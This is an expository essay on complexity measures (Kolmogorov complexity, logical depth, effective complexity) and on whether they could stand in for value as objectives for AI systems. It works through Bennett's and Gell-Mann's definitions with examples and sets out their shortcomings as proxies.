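# Complexity measures as stand-ins for value: logical depth, effective complexity, empowerment and optionality as goals for AI

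## Why a measure of complexity might stand in for value

A complexity measure is a rule that assigns an object a number according to how intricate it is, how long a description it needs or how much work went into producing it. Mathematicians and physicists devised such measures to study randomness, computation and the growth of order in nature. A small, scattered group of computer scientists, philosophers and AI researchers has since tried using them as stand-ins, or proxies, for value. They hope that a machine or an ethical theory could protect much of what matters by maximising or preserving something measurable, without anyone first writing down what human beings care about. Some use complexity as the proxy, while others count the options that remain open to a person or a machine.

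An optimiser needs a proxy for value because it searches for the action that scores best on some objective, and somebody has to supply that objective. As a contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) put it, "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". Developers today mostly avoid programming the objective by hand. They use methods such as reward modelling and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge outputs and training fits the system to their judgements. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, describes these methods as ways of optimising for human preferences. The result depends on whom the developers asked and what those people saw. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can enumerate all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. A formula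 used as the objective would at least give an answer for every state of the world, including those no human has judged.

A pattern in what people prize also suggests which formula to try. Organisms, books and cities are intricate and took a long time to make. A fire can destroy any of them in a few days, and people don't treasure what it leaves behind.

### Szabo's condor

In the short essay *Measuring Complexity* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo began by asking whether complexity is valuable or costly. He compared a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor, a vulture close to extinction. An exact description of either takes a very large number of bits, so counting bits does not distinguish them, but they have different histories. Nothing selected the gas's arrangement from among the other possible arrangements, and anyone can make another gas of the same kind. Evolution took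 millions of years to select the condor's genome from a vast number of failed birds, and Szabo wrote that most random arrangements of genes "end up in a gooey mess". To capture this difference, he turned to logical depth, which measures the computing time needed to produce an object from a near-shortest description.

A cow is about as deep as a condor, but a billion cows share much the same DNA, so losing one cow removes very little that is both deep and unique. Szabo thought deep objects do tend to be valuable, because a part that evolved or was designed for one use often serves another.

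He then turned against the idea. Someone who wants a meal or a jacket will prefer the cow. Other things being equal, a simpler tool is usually better, and so is the simpler of two scientific theories that explain the same data. He concluded that depth objectively measures the work needed to produce a thing, and that calling a thing valuable because it took a lot of work repeats the mistake he saw in Marx's labour theory of value. A commenter in the forum thread *Complexity based moral values* made a similar point by analogy with truth. True beliefs are consistent with one another, but a person who makes all their beliefs consistent may end up changing a true one to fit a false one. People do value complex things, the commenter wrote, but "this complexity is a result, not a cause".

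Knowing how hard something would be to recreate is still useful for some purposes. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to be more careful around things that nobody could recreate, such as the last condor. Whether the measure serves as a goal or only as a warning depends on how the machine uses it.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the trouble with noise

To measure the complexity of a condor or a city, one first has to describe it as a string of bits. A hundred bits completely describe a ten-by-ten board of black and white squares, with 1 for black and 0 for white, row by row. A genome has four letters, so two bits per letter are enough. For a jar of gas, one can divide the space into small cells and record what each contains. The cell size is a choice, and smaller cells give a longer string that includes more detail about the molecules' jostling.

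The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a string of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones. Written out, it would fill dozens of large hard disks, but about 55 bits are enough to give the number of ones in binary and the digit to repeat. The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a short program generates them, so their complexity is low too. For a million tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly one that contains the whole string and prints it, so K(x) is about a million.

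The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, because a translator from one language to another has the same length for every x. For short strings, that fixed amount can dominate K(x). Compressible strings are rare because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) gives a short proof, shown here with example numbers. Suppose such a program existed. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program might take a few thousand bits, including about twenty to write down the number one million. But no program of a million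 bits or fewer can print a string of that complexity, so the supposed program cannot exist.

Although K(x) cannot be computed, it can be estimated from above. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a procedure that runs every program up to roughly the length of x for a limited time, keeps the shortest one that has printed x, then repeats with more time. The estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. No computable procedure converges on K(x) from below. Finding a short program therefore proves that an object is simple, but an object may still be simple when the search has found none.

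Scott Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* answers readers who took this as a reason to drop the concept. K(x) is well defined, and ordinary compression software such as gzip gives useful upper bounds. Biologists, for example, can compare two DNA sequences by checking how much smaller they become when compressed together. Vitányi adds that compressors give reasonable estimates only on the assumption that natural data contain nothing like the digits of pi, meaning no regularity that is simple in principle but that the software can't detect. That assumption may well hold for natural data, but a machine rewarded for the size of its compressed files would have an incentive to fill the disk with digits of pi.

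Even if K(x) could be measured perfectly, it would be a poor stand-in for value, because sequences of coin tosses score highest. A machine that maximised it would turn a library into random noise, and minimising it would produce something blank. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett, who invented logical depth, concludes that K(x) is best thought of as a measure of randomness. Organised objects contain less information than random strings of the same length, because having to work or make sense constrains them. In a genome, K(x) measures the stretches that could have been different without harming the animal.

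In *Simplicity and Complexity*, Murray Gell-Mann (2001) lists a novel with many characters and subplots, the United States tax code and Japanese culture among the things people call complex, and none of these is noise. Most of the better candidate measures are built from Kolmogorov complexity, so the notebook page *Complexity Measures* is a little unfair when it jokes that writers on the subject bring Kolmogorov complexity out as an act of homage, after which it is "solemnly put away as useless for any practical application". These candidates are meant to measure organised complexity, which is structure that is neither simple repetition nor randomness.

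### The case that values need a long description

K(x) also gives a more precise form to an argument against using complexity as a stand-in for value. *Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) holds that human values are complex in Kolmogorov's sense, meaning that a program that picked out good outcomes without consulting people further would have to be long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, consciousness, truth, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom and adventure. The items do not seem to reduce to one another. A weak optimiser of happiness might promote freedom, because more freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful one would look for something that works better, such as a large number of brains set to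 maximum happiness.

Another part of the thesis is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky suggests that if a complete specification of value took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95 per cent of it. His earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes a mind that has nearly every human value but does not dislike repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

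He directs much of his criticism at people who propose what *Fake Utility Functions*, another of his essays, calls "the amazingly simple utility function". A complexity measure is a likely example, since K(x) can be defined in one sentence. Anyone who makes such a measure the whole goal is betting that a very short rule picks out the same worlds as Frankena's long list.

Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting short rules to fail is the counting result above, that most 1,000-byte strings do not compress. He puts the share that shrink to 990 bytes at under 1 in 1,024, but that is the figure for saving ten bits. For ten bytes it is less than 1 in 10²³, which makes his point stronger. But the result applies only to strings drawn at random, and whether human values resemble such a string is in dispute. The laws of physics turned out to be short, and human values might be too. The examples and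 the way values arose support his argument better. *Value is Fragile* describes human boredom as an accident of evolution, not a rule that every intelligent mind would follow. Yudkowsky grants that there is no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail.

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones, in text, nearly as well as an average person. On his reading, the complexity of human values means only that an AI has to learn them rather than have them written in by hand. He left open whether a machine that can recognise good outcomes will also pursue them. If Barnett is right, there is less need for a formula that replaces human values entirely, though a formula might still help check an objective that a machine has learned imperfectly.

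### Entropy, mutual information and agents

Some of the proposals need tools that deal in probabilities. Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, belongs to a source of messages and not to any single message. If message x turns up with probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

the average number of bits one learns on seeing a message. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Grünwald and Vitányi stress the contrast with K(x): a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is a string of enormous complexity. When the source itself has a short description, though, the average K(x) of its messages comes out close to its entropy.

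Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Picture a panel with four buttons, one of which a person presses at random. If each button opens a different door, the open door reveals which button it was, and the mutual information between button and door is 2 bits. If the buttons work in pairs, it is 1 bit. If all four open the same door, it is zero, and the choice of button makes no difference to anything. Empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence over its own future, builds on this quantity.

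Mutual information can also be defined for two individual strings, as K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together. Bennett estimates that two cells from opposite ends of the same animal share at least about a hundred million bits, mostly because both carry the same genome.

The remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. An agent in one state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its Q-value for an action, written Q(s,a), is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

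Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a garden. The state consists of the robot's position and the condition of a tulip bed. Delivery earns 10 points, and each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The straight route takes two moves and flattens the tulips, while the path around them takes four. The Q-value of setting out straight ahead is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and that of taking the path is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The robot flattens the tulips, which is the correct choice under its reward because the reward doesn't depend on them. If the same robot's goal were instead to photograph tulips in flower, every action would have a Q-value of zero once the bed was flattened. Some proposed penalties on side effects rely on this kind of drop in Q-values for other goals to detect damage that the robot's own reward leaves out.

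### Maximise it, penalise changes in it, or keep it from falling

A designer who has chosen a measure M, of complexity or options, still has to decide what the robot should do with it. Say the garden now scores 100. One plan would raise the score to 150, another would leave it unchanged, and a third would lower it to 60.

If the robot's goal is to maximise M, it takes the plan that reaches 150 and then looks for one that reaches 1,000. This is the most demanding use of the measure, because the highest-scoring worlds the robot could bring about have to be ones that people would want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, applies here: a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Among gardens that gardeners have made, those with high scores may well be good, but an optimiser also searches arrangements that no gardener would think of. Formal results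 on proxies, covered later, give conditions under which a measure and its target diverge.

Designers can instead penalize changes in M. The robot keeps its ordinary task, delivering the parcel, and loses points for moving the score away from 100 in either direction. M then only has to register damage, rather than define what a good world looks like. But the robot has as much reason to avoid improving the garden as to avoid ruining it, and someone has to decide what to count as a change, since gardens grow and wither on their own.

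The mildest use of the measure is to require only that M not fall. The plans that end at 150 and at 100 are then equally acceptable, and only the one that ends at 60 is ruled out. Even this rule depends on the choice of measure, because the robot may destroy one thing and make up the lost score with another. K(x) fails here too. If a library burns in a sealed hall, a molecule-by-molecule description of the hall's contents is longer after the fire, when it has to describe smoke and hot air, than before.

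## Logical depth: what it measures and what it ignores

Charles Bennett gave the full definition of logical depth in a 1988 essay, *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity*. He asked what makes a message worth receiving and placed the value in its "buried redundancy", the parts that the receiver could have worked out alone, but only with great effort. On this view, a message's value is the work it saves the receiver. Bennett rejected unpredictability as the source of value because it would make a record of coin tosses the most valuable message of all, and he rejected obvious repetition because the receiver could fill it in without help. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) reprints his conclusion: "We propose depth as a formal measure of value."

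A chess endgame table, an example from *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), fits this idea well. It lists whether each legal position with only a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. The rules of chess and of optimal play determine every entry, so the table has a short description, and thus low Kolmogorov complexity, but filling it in takes a great deal of computing. A player who downloads the table skips that computing, even though the rules already implied everything in it.

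That player wants to know who wins, but Bennett's definition measures only the work behind a message, not whether anyone wants the result. The omission is harmless in a theory of how order arises in nature, which was his main use for the definition. It matters more when people treat depth as valuable in itself, as Jean-Paul Delahaye and Clément Vidal do in *Universal Ethics*.

### Running time and the significance level

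According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett first considered defining the depth of a string x as the running time of its shortest program. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, explains this idea by comparing the programs that print x to rival explanations of x. The shortest program makes the fewest assumptions, so its running time counts the steps in the most plausible history of x.

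The trouble is that a program a few bits longer may finish in a fraction of the time and be almost as plausible. Bennett therefore added a second number, the significance level s:

D_s(x) = min { T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p\*| < s }.

Here U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program that makes U print x, T(p) is the running time of p, |p| is its length in bits, and p\* is the shortest program that prints p. The difference |p| − |p\*| is the number of bits by which p can be compressed. D_s(x) is the shortest running time among programs for x that can be compressed by fewer than s bits.

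Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 500 bits long, cannot be compressed, and runs for a year. The other is 530 bits long and runs for a second, but it can be compressed to 500 bits. At a significance level of 20 bits, the quick program is excluded because it can be compressed by more than 20 bits, so the string's depth is a year. At a level of 40, the quick program is allowed, so the depth is one second. The 30 surplus bits measure how contrived the quick explanation is. Accepting it is like accepting that a fair coin came up tails 30 times in a row, which happens about once in a billion tries.

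Raising the margin s lets in more programs, so depth can only stay the same or fall. *On the logical depth function* (2013) shows that the depth of an n-bit string drops to roughly n log n steps once the margin is wide enough to admit a program that contains the string and prints it. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) uses a close variant of the definition, which compares each program with the shortest one for x. It proves that, for some infinite sequences of strings, one extra bit of margin cuts the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Bennett treats s like a statistical confidence level, setting it at some safe value and then leaving it out of the discussion. Anyone who ranked objects by depth would have to justify their choice of s, because changing it by one bit could change how some objects rank.

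### Zeros, coin tosses, pi and a string built to be deep

A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because printing them from a verbatim copy takes almost no time. Bennett also gives the example of a string that alternates zeros with random bits, which a computer can produce quickly from the random bits. Unlike K(x), depth therefore gives noise a low score.

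Bennett suggests the second million digits of pi as a string that might be deep. Nobody knows a small, fast program that prints them, but a small, slower one can compute pi, discard the first million digits and print the next million. The digits are only a candidate because nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Even if they are deep, their depth would be modest. *Algorithmic statistics* notes that the time needed to compute digits of pi is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. A modern laptop can compute the first two million in about a second.

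Bennett proves that deep strings exist by constructing one through diagonalisation, the technique mathematicians use to prove that some functions are uncomputable. The construction uses a second definition of depth, based on algorithmic probability. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that a computer given coin tosses as its program prints x and stops. Each program of L bits that does this contributes 2^−L to the total. A string is t-deep with b bits of confidence if programs that finish in fewer than t steps contribute less than a fraction 2^−b of its algorithmic probability.

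With N = 10,000, a program can simulate every computation shorter than 2^10,000 steps, then print the first 10,000-bit string whose probability, counting only those computations, is below 2^−5,000. Such a string must exist, because there are 2^10,000 strings of that length, and if each had a probability of at least 2^−5,000, the total would be at least 2^5,000, far above the maximum of 1. But this program is a short description of the string. If its instructions take 1,000 bits, plus about 13 to write down N, the string's full probability is at least 2^−1,013. The simulated computations contribute less than 2^−5,000 to that probability, a share below 2^−3,987. The string is therefore 2^10,000 steps deep, with nearly 4,000 bits of confidence.

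Nobody will ever see this string, because running the program would take time and memory that Bennett calls "utterly nonphysical". The string is still a problem for the idea that depth measures worth. It would be worth more than any organism or book on Earth, even though a reader could learn from it only that no quick program is likely to have printed it.

### The slow growth law

Bennett wanted a measure that could not increase quickly, because organisation in nature doesn't. His blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* compares a flask of sterile nutrient with the bacterial culture it would become if someone added a single bacterium. The second law of thermodynamics allows the sterile flask to turn into a culture unaided, since free energy falls in the process, but nobody expects this to happen. Bennett's slow growth law adds the missing constraint that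 a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and that a fast process involving chance can do so only with low probability.

The deterministic half follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose a simple process quickly turned a shallow string x into y. A fast, near-shortest program for x, followed by the process, would then be a fast and compact program for y, so y could not be deep. A process that uses chance could produce a deep string through a lucky run of coin tosses, but this is rare. The theorem allows running times to grow by a polynomial and the confidence level to shift slightly. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a much more direct proof for infinite sequences.

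The slow growth law is the best argument for connecting depth with worth. It limits how fast depth can grow but not how fast it can fall, just as some valuable things take centuries to make and can burn in days. A machine can quickly raise K(x) by filling a disk with random bits, but the law prevents it from doing the same with deep strings unless it has some to copy. However, a long and pointless calculation can also produce depth, provided that no shortcut leads to the same output.

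An object can be old without being deep. Bennett points out that an old rock contains evidence of its age, for instance in its isotopes, but is shallow if a computer can quickly simulate its long, uneventful history. (Thermodynamic depth, a rival measure, depends on the history itself and would rate the rock highly.) Similarly, the sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium reveals its age, but its hot, turbulent gas soon erases details such as where the sunspots were.

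### The choice of computer, and why nobody can compute depth

Program length and running time, the two parts of the definition, both depend on the computer. As with K(x), switching computers changes program lengths by at most a constant c. *From Grind to Grasp* shows for a closely related definition that, if the way of counting work stays the same, the depth at margin s on one machine lies between the depths at margins s + c and s − c on the other. Running times also change. In Bennett's example, one machine needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t, so 1,000 steps become 1,004,023. He said in a talk that strings should be longer than a few thousand bits before anyone relies on their depth.

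An audience member asked Bennett about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. The genome would be shallow on such a machine. Bennett answered that a computer with the genome built in could not fairly count as simple. That is reasonable, but it means someone has to judge which computers are simple.

The choice between serial and parallel machines matters more for ethics. A serial machine performs one step at a time, so the time it needs to simulate two unrelated histories is the sum of the times for each. A parallel machine runs them side by side and needs only the time for the longer one. Bennett raised the point when someone asked whether a beer-can tab is as complex as the civilisation that made it. On a parallel machine, the rest of the civilisation adds depth only if it contains things one wouldn't expect from just any society that makes beer cans.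 On a serial machine, the difference in depth between the tab and the civilisation may be larger. Someone who equates depth with worth has to choose between the two machines, and on the parallel one a second planet full of life, as old and eventful as the first, would add almost no worth.

Even with the computer fixed, no program can calculate depth for every string, because no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop (the halting problem). It is possible in principle to prove that a deep string is deep by running every program for d steps, collecting those that print the string in that time, and searching for a way to compress each of them by s bits. The effort is exponential, but the search eventually succeeds if the string is deep. Proving a string shallow would require showing that some program that prints it within d steps cannot be compressed by s bits, and no general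 method can do that.

Depth is easier to estimate when an object's origin is known. If the process that made the object can be simulated on a computer in time t, the slow growth law implies that the object is unlikely to be much deeper than t. When the origin is unknown, estimates tend to be too low because, as Bennett observes, whatever people have not yet understood looks more random and less deep than it is. A machine that valued things by their apparent depth would therefore tend to underrate those it could not understand, such as a text in an undeciphered script.

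### Copies, fragments and noise

Copying a string hardly changes its depth, and neither does padding it with zeros or random digits. Suppose a book's near-shortest program runs for a trillion steps. A program for a thousand copies does the same calculation and then prints the result a thousand times, which adds a few bits to its length and a little printing time. Misprints make almost as little difference, because the program can compute the clean text and then apply a list of errors, which makes it longer but barely slower. However, noise lowers the significance level at which one can claim the depth, so enough noise will eventually hide the evidence for it.

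The flask of bacteria is therefore only slightly deeper than the one bacterium that started it. A small fragment can also hold evidence of a long history. A microscopic fossil can be evidence of a very long evolution, and Bennett writes that a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a nontrivial history. But a fragment can be too small. *Computation and Civilization* (Bennett 2013) shows a pattern that spreads from one small irregularity in a row of cells updated by a fixed rule. Only a big enough piece of the pattern contains enough evidence to infer the whole history.

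If logical depth measured value, a forest of a million oaks would be worth barely more than one acorn. Felling all but one of the oaks would then count as almost no harm, and a machine penalised only for lost depth would incur almost no penalty for doing so.

In the same 2013 talk, Bennett tried out depth "as a measure of good". He saw an advantage in that it makes losing the last copy of a good book or the last member of a species especially bad, as in Szabo's comparison of the condor and the cow. Copying protects against such losses, and he thought that even a major asteroid strike would probably spare some copy of Shakespeare's works. He also saw a difficulty, because the measure makes many copies hardly more valuable than one, and people would like to believe that the happiness of many is not "like many copies of a good book".

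Bennett answered that people's experiences differ so much that they scarcely overlap. Someone in the audience asked whether each tree might also be unique, which would make beavers great evildoers. Bennett conceded that this was a good question and supposed that individuality fades away somewhere between humans and bacteria.

Bennett's reply shows that people are not copies of one another, but it doesn't show that logical depth reflects their differences. Two lives may differ in countless details, but if those details are mostly accidents, they add information without adding much depth, just as padding with random digits does. Bennett comes close to saying this in his blog post. He writes that if deterministic, random-looking choices replaced every accident in the Earth's history, the objects in that substitute world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity and about the same depth as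 ours. The accidents that make one person's memories different from another's would then add little depth. The problem is worse on a parallel machine, since a billion lives running side by side take about as long to simulate as one.

Accidents also show that something can be hard to replace without being deep, although Bennett links the two when he suggests that a good deed builds "something that would be hard to replace if destroyed". If a parish register burns and nobody made a copy, no amount of computing will recover its list of names, because nothing else in the world determines which names were on it. Yet the list is shallow, even given the rest of the world, because a program that contains the names prints them at once. An endgame table, by contrast, is deep but can always be recomputed, although this takes a lot of computation.

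### The beer-can tab and the Alhambra

In the talk that became *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett described finding a beer-can pull-tab on the ground outside the hotel. He called it "a trivial and worthless byproduct of biological evolution", but nobody would expect such an object to exist unless something like biological evolution had produced it. He said the pull-tab therefore made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that brewed the beer. Deep objects often make their surroundings deeper in this way.

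The physicist Joel Lebowitz asked how the beer-can tab compared with the Alhambra, the Moorish palace in Granada. Bennett replied that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". Both contain evidence of the general course of biological and cultural evolution, but the palace may also contain evidence of processes that a society doesn't need in order to make beer cans.

The palace and the litter outside it share such a long history that what the builders added makes little difference to their logical depth. The same reasoning would put a Rembrandt close to a child's crayon drawing, another pair Lebowitz had asked about. Logical depth is therefore of little use as a measure of worth for most of the choices people face.

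Bennett also defines relative depth, which leaves out the depth an object shares with whatever is taken as given. An object y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x runs slowly. A second copy of a book has almost no depth relative to the first. Relative to the rest of the civilisation around it, the Alhambra has only the depth that its own making added, and a beer-can tab has practically none. Relative depth is the better candidate for measuring a loss, provided the person measuring it can say what should count as given.

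At the end of the discussion of *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett reasoned from the tab's contamination of the ground that "not much depth is ever destroyed". If so, a rule against reducing the world's depth would forbid very little. An army could flatten the Alhambra and leave rubble full of carved tile, nearly as deep as the palace. In 2013, however, Bennett argued that Hiroshima lost a great deal of complexity in a few seconds. He listed private thoughts, social relationships and some artefacts that could not be restored from the rubble or the survivors' memories. By plain depth, the ruins of a modern city are about as deep as the city was. His judgement makes sense only if the loss is measured relative to what survived, and even that measure would miss the accidental part of those thoughts.

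### Two shallow strings that are deep together

Adding up the depths of separate objects can also go wrong in the other direction. Let x be a deep string and r a string of coin tosses of the same length. Combine them bit by bit with the operation XOR, which gives 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ, and call the result y. Eight bits are far too few for real depth, but they are enough to show the arithmetic:

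| String | Bits |
|---|---|
| x (stands for a deep string) | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| r (coin tosses) | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
| y = x XOR r | 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 |

Because r is random, every possible y was equally likely, so y on its own is just as random. Both strings are almost certainly shallow. But XORing r with y gives back x at once, so the pair must be deep, or the slow growth law would fail. The pair's depth comes from x, which was needed to make y, rather than from putting the two strings together.

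Cryptographers use the same operation to encrypt a file with a random key. Suppose an archive stores the only copy of a novel in this form, keeping the encrypted text and the key in separate buildings. An inspector who measured each file separately would find two shallow strings and might approve deleting either one, which would destroy the novel. A machine that protects depth therefore can't just measure each object separately, however accurately. It has to consider what each object makes possible together with all the others.

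### Death and unrealised potential

Andreas Albrecht, another physicist in the discussion, asked what happens to the complexity of the flask after the bacteria die. Bennett said it would be lower, depending on how soon one looks. The contents are probably still pretty deep just after the bacteria die, but become shallow again once they have decayed into an equilibrium mixture of carbon dioxide, water and so on.

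Bennett explains the second part with the row of cells. Early on, the shortest way to specify the pattern is to give the simple starting state and the number of steps to run. If the system runs for an immensely long time after reaching equilibrium, the number of steps takes about as many bits to write down as the pattern itself. A program that reproduces the true history is then no shorter than one that contains the pattern and prints it, so the pattern no longer provides evidence of a long past.

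Logical depth therefore changes as a body decays, but hardly changes when the person dies. Bennett intended this. He wanted a measure that would count a dead body, a book and a fossil as complex, since none of them would plausibly turn up in a universe without self-organisation. That is useful to a physicist looking for traces of evolution, but as a measure of worth it ranks a person who died a minute ago about equal to one who is alive.

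Logical depth also ignores potential. Bennett calls a string "ambitious" if it starts a computer on a long calculation that eventually ends. Such a string can itself be shallow, even random, because it contains no evidence that anyone has done the calculation. His term "wise" comes closer to the useful message he began with. A wise object is deep and also makes a "large and interesting family" of other deep objects shallow relative to it. A table of answers to a whole class of hard problems would do this, saving its owner work many times over. But Bennett gives no formula for deciding which families are interesting.

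## Effective complexity and other measures of structure

Logical depth measures how long a near-shortest description takes to run. The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, which they define in non-technical terms as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. It excludes the accidental details that give noise its large K(x).

Gell-Mann liked to explain effective complexity with neckties. One tie had stripes in three colours that repeated at fixed spacings, so its pattern had a short description. Another was hand-painted and needed a very long description. He left soup and wine stains out of the descriptions, but conceded that a dry cleaner might treat the stains as the regularity and the pattern as incidental.

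To separate an object's regularities from its accidental details, he imagined the object as one member of a large set whose members share the regularities but differ in the details. Each member has a probability, and physicists call such a set an ensemble. A description of the tie then has two parts, like a program and its data. The first specifies the ensemble, and the second identifies the tie within it.

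### Total information and a biased coin

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made this precise. They treat an ensemble E as a theory that might explain a string x. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that computes the theory's probabilities, and the entropy H(E) is the number of bits that the theory leaves to chance. The sum is the total information:

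Σ(E) = K(E) + H(E).

A good theory must meet two conditions. First, x must be typical of it, meaning that E(x) ≥ 2^(−H(E)(1+δ)), so x is not much less probable than an ordinary outcome. Second, the total information must be at most K(x) + Δ. This total can't fall far below K(x), because a theory and an address together describe x. The effective complexity of x is the smallest K(E) among theories that meet both conditions. The user chooses the tolerances δ and Δ.

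Consider a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Suppose the record contains exactly 900,000 heads, spread evenly, with no other pattern. Its Kolmogorov complexity is then about 469,000 bits. Suppose also that 100 bits are enough to describe a simple coin-tossing theory, and that Δ is 1,000 bits.

| Theory | K(E) | H(E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
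| A coin with 90 per cent heads | 100 | 469,000 | 469,100 |
| The first half of the record verbatim, then the biased coin | 234,600 | 234,500 | 469,100 |
| The whole record verbatim | 469,000 | 0 | 469,000 |

The record is typical of all four theories, but the fair coin's total is more than half a million bits too high. Of the other three, the biased coin has the smallest K(E), so the effective complexity of the record is about 100 bits. The order of the heads and tails counts as accident.

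With Δ at 600,000 bits, the fair coin would qualify too. Ay and colleagues note that every string becomes effectively simple once Δ is large enough.

### Random strings, complex strings and depth

Effective complexity is low for noise, as intended. Ay and colleagues prove that an incompressible string of n bits has an effective complexity of at most about log n, plus smaller terms. This is because the theory that all strings of length n are equally likely explains the string well enough, and stating that theory takes little more than specifying n. For a million coin tosses, the bound is about 20 bits plus a constant.

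They also prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their full length. These strings are rare and are atypical members of every set that has a short description, and nobody has found one in nature. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014) discusses sophistication, a measure similar to effective complexity that uses sets instead of probabilities. The only known way to produce a highly sophisticated string is a diagonal argument, like the one used to construct Bennett's deep string.

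A short program that uses chance almost certainly produces an output with low sophistication. The set of outputs about as probable as the actual one has a short description, and the actual output is almost certainly a typical member of that set. If the laws of physics have a short description and chance supplied the rest, as Gell-Mann believed, the state of the universe is an output of this kind.

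That is awkward for his account of where complexity comes from. He attributed most of the effective complexity around us to "frozen accidents", chance events that later produce a great deal of regularity. One likely example is that living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids rather than their mirror images. But for a herd of a thousand cloned cows with a genome that does not compress, one good theory is that somebody drew the genome at random and copied it a thousand times. This theory has a tiny K(E) and assigns the whole genome to chance, even though every cow carries it, so under the formal definition the frozen accident adds almost nothing to the herd's effective complexity.

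A third theorem connects effective complexity with logical depth. For most strings x there is a threshold, roughly the number of bits needed to write down the value of x's Kolmogorov complexity, which is a few dozen bits for a million-bit string. If x's effective complexity exceeds this threshold by more than a constant, its logical depth is greater than any easily described computable function, such as a tower of exponents as tall as x's Kolmogorov complexity. The proof establishes the contrapositive. If a near-shortest program printed x within the time given by such a function, the set of all strings that programs of that length print within that time would be a theory with a short description. Since x would be typical of that set, its effective complexity would be low.

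Below the threshold, depth can be large or small. Gell-Mann's example of great depth with very little effective complexity is the energy levels of atomic nuclei. When he was a student, physicists expected the laws behind these levels to be extremely complex. They now think that two simple theories determine the levels, although the calculations were still too elaborate for the computers of 2001. An estimate of the effective complexity of a table of energy levels made before this discovery would have been far too high.

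The theorem is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect valuable things by their effective complexity. No natural process has run for a time anywhere near a tower of exponents, so by the slow growth law natural objects are almost certainly not that deep. The effective complexities of a novel, a condor's genome and a record of coin tosses should then all fall below the threshold and differ by at most a few dozen bits plus a constant.

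Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2010), in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations*, reach a similar result for long records of any process whose statistics do not change over time. If Δ may grow as a fixed fraction of the record's length, however small, a typical record again has an effective complexity of about log n. The proof uses as its theory the set of all strings that Lempel–Ziv, a standard compression algorithm, shrinks below a certain size. Describing this set requires only the length of the strings and the compression rate, however complicated the process was. The tolerance is large, since one per cent of a million bits is 10,000 bits, enough to describe a lot of structure. But a variant that adds the excess over K(x) to the score, instead of using a fixed allowance, also stays small compared with the length of the record.

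### Who decides which regularities count

Gell-Mann and Lloyd knew about this problem and wrote, "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" (quoted by Ay and colleagues). To address it, they let the observer add constraints that limit which theories are considered.

Ay and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants to explain the present state of the universe. This scientist accepts only theories that make it likely that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is near 1/137. Another scientist who regards that value as an accident accepts more theories, and will tend to find a lower effective complexity for the same universe. Adding a constraint on theories can never lower the effective complexity. Constraints can also come from knowledge of how the data arose, such as the temperature of a gas.

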